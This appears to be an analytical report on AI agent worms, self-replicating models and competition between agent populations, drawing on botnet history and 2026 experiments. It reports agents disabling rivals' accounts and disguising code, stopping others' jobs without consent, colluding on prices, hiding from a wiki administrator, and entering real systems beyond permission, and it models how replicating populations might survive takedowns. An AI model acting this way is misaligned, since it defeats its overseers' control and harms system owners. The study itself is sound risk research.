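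Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a laboratory worm that devises a separate attack for each machine. It runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the results of 15 runs, each a week long, on a network of 33 hosts. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. It exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The network was deliberately vulnerable, so the worm would probably do less well against properly maintained machines.

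In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, split a model with 26 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 1,400 an hour.

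Zhou and Freeman also released an AI worm on a network of eight simulated Android devices. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials when it used GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them reliably. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

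Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. Zhou and Freeman also treat the result as an upper bound. But the missing login has a real-world parallel, because Kimwolf reached huge numbers of Android devices through an exposed debugging service.

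The objection about instructions matters less when a criminal releases an agent worm, because the criminal can tell it to spread. An agent that replicated on its own initiative would need a lasting motive, which Palisade's researchers think current systems may lack. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own.

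### Agents that fought over one machine

The closest evidence on rivalry comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Over four hours, although nobody had told them to attack anyone, the agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

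The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some of those truces came only after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that share a limited resource while working for different people. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. Agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. A single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% and 32%.

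Some agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. An AI judge decided whether the other agent had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its decisions against human judgments.

In both experiments, the agents already had access to the machine or the budget and were competing to finish a task. The experiments show that some agents will evict others without instructions to do so, but not that agents would go looking for hosts to take.

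### Whether eviction would carry over

Botnet operators evict rivals because two programs on one device share its bandwidth or processor. A population of AI agents would have a similar reason to evict rivals whenever one copy needs most of a host's memory. On a television box with 4 gigabytes of memory, even a fifteenth of a 26-billion-parameter model leaves little room for a second population. A large server might hold several copies, in which case a population would gain less by evicting its rivals.

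Splitting a model across devices also makes it easier to disrupt. If it needs all 15 boxes at once and each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model runs only 0.95^15, or 46%, of the time. A rival that took over one box would stop it until the population found a replacement. Spare copies of each piece would help but would need more hosts.

Agents might recognise rivals better than Mirai did. Mirai searched for malware its author knew about, so new variants escaped it. An agent can examine an unfamiliar program and judge what it does. But the agents in Anthropic's experiment also used their understanding of their rivals to disguise themselves, so better recognition doesn't guarantee more successful evictions.

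### Whether populations would separate into niches

Hajime and Mozi rarely met on the same device because each had a fixed set of exploits, and the two sets mostly worked on different devices. Populations of AI agents would stay separate in this way only if they continued to differ in which machines they could break into or run on. Agents that devise new attacks would weaken the difference in what they can break into. If a population can read a public security notice and write an exploit from it, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, its rivals can't keep a known flaw to themselves for long.

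Differences in hardware may last longer. Populations that use large models need servers with powerful graphics processors, while those that use smaller models can run on cheaper machines. But Zhou and Freeman got a model with 9 billion parameters to set itself up on 8 of the 9 kinds of hardware they tested, so populations with similar models would probably overlap in the machines they could use.

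Populations built on the same model might also make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one software project, 18 of them independently created a branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Small differences in the information agents receive can lead them to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they distributed their requests well. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Gemini groups improved from 5.04 to 7.25 with different numbers, but Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition.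 Agents on different hosts already have different addresses and surroundings, so some populations might spread out without any plan.

### Whether size would be an advantage

Larger Mirai botnets tended to find open devices sooner because they had more hosts scanning. A population of AI agents would have the same advantage if its copies search independently, but copies that have to coordinate may work less efficiently as the population grows.

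In Paliskara and colleagues' budget experiment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and the share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82% to 25%. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. A hierarchy might therefore restore the advantage of size, but it would also give defenders or rivals a leader to attack.

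Large groups can also learn from more attempts, provided the copies share what they find. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an actual attack in which OpenAI agents used exploits that others had posted on a message board. A rival that could read the notes would get the same benefit, just as small Mirai botnets copied passwords from larger ones.

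### Whether populations would depend on reseeding

Mirai's operators kept returning to devices that had restarted. An agent population has no operator to do this, so its own hosts would have to replace every loss. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to have a doubling time of days. If the doubling time is three days, and the estimate leaves out hosts lost to restarts, each host causes about 0.23 new infections a day. An infection would then have to last 4.3 days on average for R0 to reach 1.

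The median Hajime infection lasted about six hours. At that rate of loss, a slow replicator that exists only in memory would almost certainly die out. It would need to survive restarts, as Mozi does, or spread much faster.

Moving the weights also takes time. At four bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters is a 13-gigabyte file, which takes almost three hours to send over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second. A Mirai operator, by comparison, took back a restarted device in 1.5 hours on average. The agents' first serious competitors on cheap devices would probably be ordinary botnets, which have tiny programs and already control many of the hosts.

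A population could reseed itself from a few powerful, stable machines. The worm built by Guan and colleagues can use captured machines to run the model for other copies, so the machines hosting those copies don't need enough memory to run it. The machines running the model would be as important to the worm as loading servers were to Mirai, and defenders could concentrate on finding them. If the copies instead downloaded their weights from a public website, the site's owner could remove the file, although it might still be available elsewhere.

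### What a takedown would leave for rivals

Aisuru gained many of Rapper Bot's devices because Rapper Bot's takedown had left them vulnerable. The same would happen with AI agents if a takedown stopped one population but left its hosts open to another. This could easily occur if the first population relied on a commercial model, because the model's provider could close the accounts and stop every copy at once without repairing the hosts. A rival population running on an open-weight model could then take over those hosts.

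A population of agents with no central server or account would be harder to stop, because defenders would have to clean its hosts one at a time. Rivals would gain less from this cleanup than from the shutdown of a central server or account, because the hosts would become available gradually and defenders could repair each one before reconnecting it.

Rivals would also gain little if the takedown exploited a weakness in the underlying model. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a file or message that shut down one population might also shut down others built from the same model. Mirai variants shared code too, but an operator could edit it in minutes, while retraining a model would be much harder for a population of agents.

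### If agents repaired the way in

Mirai and Hajime closed ports, but their hosts became vulnerable again after a restart. An agent might be able to repair the flaw it used to get in, or replace the factory password with a random one and save it. It could then return to the device after losing it, while its rivals could not.

In the simple model, the botnet with the higher R0 wins because every host eventually becomes open to both. If lost hosts were open only to their previous holder, a head start would matter more than efficiency in spreading. A better-spreading rival couldn't displace a weaker population that got there first, and each population would keep roughly the share it had when the open hosts ran out.

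Agents couldn't always repair a device, because only the maker can replace the software on many cheap ones. A copy that fixed the flaw but couldn't save a secret way back in might lose the device at the next restart. So populations would have a reason to repair only those devices where they could survive restarts or keep a secret password. The owner still wouldn't get a proper repair, because the agents would keep their access.

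### If agents bargained

Rival populations might divide hosts by agreement. Some of the Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's experiment proposed a contest to see which language performed best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In a separate pricing experiment, three to eight agents that were each supposed to maximise their own profit began to collude almost immediately. They matched prices to the penny even after the researchers removed their private messages.

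But the agents that made peace over the program were copies of one model, and they were in conflict only because the researchers had given each a different target language. They could also ask a human to settle it. Populations that need the same hosts to survive have a real conflict and no higher authority to enforce a deal. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying a cooperative partner, agents that could talk to each other still all betrayed one another at the same moment. A truce would be more likely if each population could check whether the other was keeping to it and retaliate if not.

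### Two readings of rivalry

The hopeful reading is that rivalry limits each population and makes it easier to detect. We can use the takeover model to estimate roughly how much it limits them. Suppose again that population A has an R0 of 2, population B has an R0 of 1.5, and both lose hosts at the same rate. Alone, A occupies half the pool. If B can take over A's hosts half as easily as it infects unoccupied ones (α = ½), A settles at 13% of the pool and B at 27%, leaving 60% unoccupied. Rivalry cuts A's share by almost three quarters but reduces the total share of occupied hosts only from 50% to 40%.

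Fights also crash programs, disable accounts and increase traffic, any of which may lead an owner to investigate. When agents in Anthropic's experiment made a truce, they often wrote down what had happened and asked a person to intervene. Agents avoiding human control would have no reason to do that.

On a pessimistic reading, competition favors aggressive, well-hidden agents. In the same model, A spreads better, but B eliminates it once α exceeds ⅔, so the surviving population is the one best at taking hosts from others. Paliskara and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs without consent usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, though the interference may not have caused the higher scores.

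Selection of this kind requires differences that later copies inherit. Copies with identical weights can still inherit notes, tools and instructions, and notes clearly improved later generations in Zhou and Freeman's test. Notes can also preserve ways of hiding. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on a German programmers' wiki. The agents exchanged advice there on evading restrictions. When an administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, they made backup pages, including one with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would be among the last deleted.

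The wiki agents were cooperating against an administrator, so concealment can arise without rivals. Defenders would also select for concealment by removing the copies they could find. Rivalry encourages aggression more clearly than it encourages concealment. The record of newer models such as Mythos 5 suggests that more capable models aren't always more aggressive, but a criminal could choose an aggressive model or train one.

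Both readings can be right at different times. While open hosts are plentiful, populations can grow without meeting. A population that doubles every three days and loses no hosts grows from one host to a million in about two months. Fighting would become important only as the pool filled, and by then defenders would be facing large populations.

### How AI changes the pool itself

The size of the pool is b/(d + k). AI that finds flaws for attackers raises b, the daily inflow, because previously safe devices become vulnerable. AI that helps people repair devices raises k, which here includes both repairs and bricking.

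With the earlier figures of b = 5,000 and d = 0.001, the pool holds 5 million devices. If newly discovered flaws double b, the pool grows to 10 million. Repairs that remove another 0.1% of the pool each day bring it back to 5 million.

When the pool of hosts grows, infections grow by a larger proportion, because a bigger pool also raises the R0 of malware that scans at random. A botnet or agent population with an R0 of 2 in the original pool of 5 million would occupy half of it, or 2.5 million hosts. In a pool of 10 million, it would have an R0 of 4 and occupy three quarters, or 7.5 million.

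Flaws arrive irregularly, so the speed of repair matters as well. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in 500,000 devices. If repairs reach 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable devices each day, about 485,000 are still vulnerable after a month, compared with about 21,000 if automatic updates reach 10% a day.

Both defenders and attackers can use the vulnerabilities that AI agents find. In one Anthropic experiment, 45 cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. If a maker learns of a flaw first and can update its products automatically, few devices need ever join the pool of hosts that botnets compete for. No one issues updates for an abandoned router, so finding a flaw in it can only help attackers.

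Skill also limits attackers, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. Few people can develop the exploits that the most damaging worms need, which must spread without any action by users, gain high privileges and work on widely used software. The paper's survey and risk model suggest that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, worms that damage data could plausibly add billions of dollars a year in economic losses.

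Attackers don't need such exploits to take over insecure IoT devices such as cameras, since many still accept factory passwords. AI may therefore increase the supply of vulnerable computers and servers more than that of vulnerable cameras. But computers usually receive updates faster, which would limit the increase.

### AI as a vigilante

A person could send agents to repair strangers' devices without permission. That person would need less skill than Hajime's author and could treat each device differently. An agent might recognise that a recorder belongs to a hospital and leave it alone. But to find out, it might have to read the hospital's files, which is a more serious intrusion than closing a port. Even if the agents broke only one device in 1,000, they would break 1,000 devices in a campaign to repair a million.

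If capable agents were easy to access, more people could intervene, which would make the unilateralist's curse worse. Many copies of one model create a different problem because their errors aren't independent. If 20 copies always made the same decision, they would be less likely to wrongly decide to brick some routers than at least one of 20 people judging independently. But if the copies did make that mistake, all 20 would act on it.

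An agent might also decide by itself to enter a system and fix it, though there is no known case of this. The closest evidence concerns agents that exceeded their permission for other reasons. Anthropic examined four incidents in 2026 in which Claude entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude kept trying to solve the exercise, except in some cases where it tried to end the task, and it didn't hide what it had done. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when the researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

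Those incidents show that an agent may enter a stranger's system to complete its task, but they aren't evidence that it wants to protect anyone. The OpenAI agents that took part in the attack could have tried to report or stop it, but the Cooperative AI Foundation knows of no evidence that any of them did.

The agents in the budget experiment came a little closer to a vigilante's reasoning when they stopped other people's jobs and the group's result improved. But the people running those jobs hadn't agreed to this, and might have had good reasons for running them that the agents didn't know.

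Small models that could run on cheap devices may also be bad at staying within limits. Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model a list of three household devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. Saxton tested only one model on one evening, but a repair agent on a router would face the same kind of limit, and breaking it could do more harm.

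Speed is another obstacle for protective agents. Mirai reached 64,500 hosts in 20 hours. A protective agent that started on one device and doubled every three days would need about 48 days to reach as many. It could help before an outbreak or clean up afterwards, but it couldn't contain one already spreading. An internet provider that filtered the vulnerable port would protect all its customers within hours, and could reopen the port if something went wrong.
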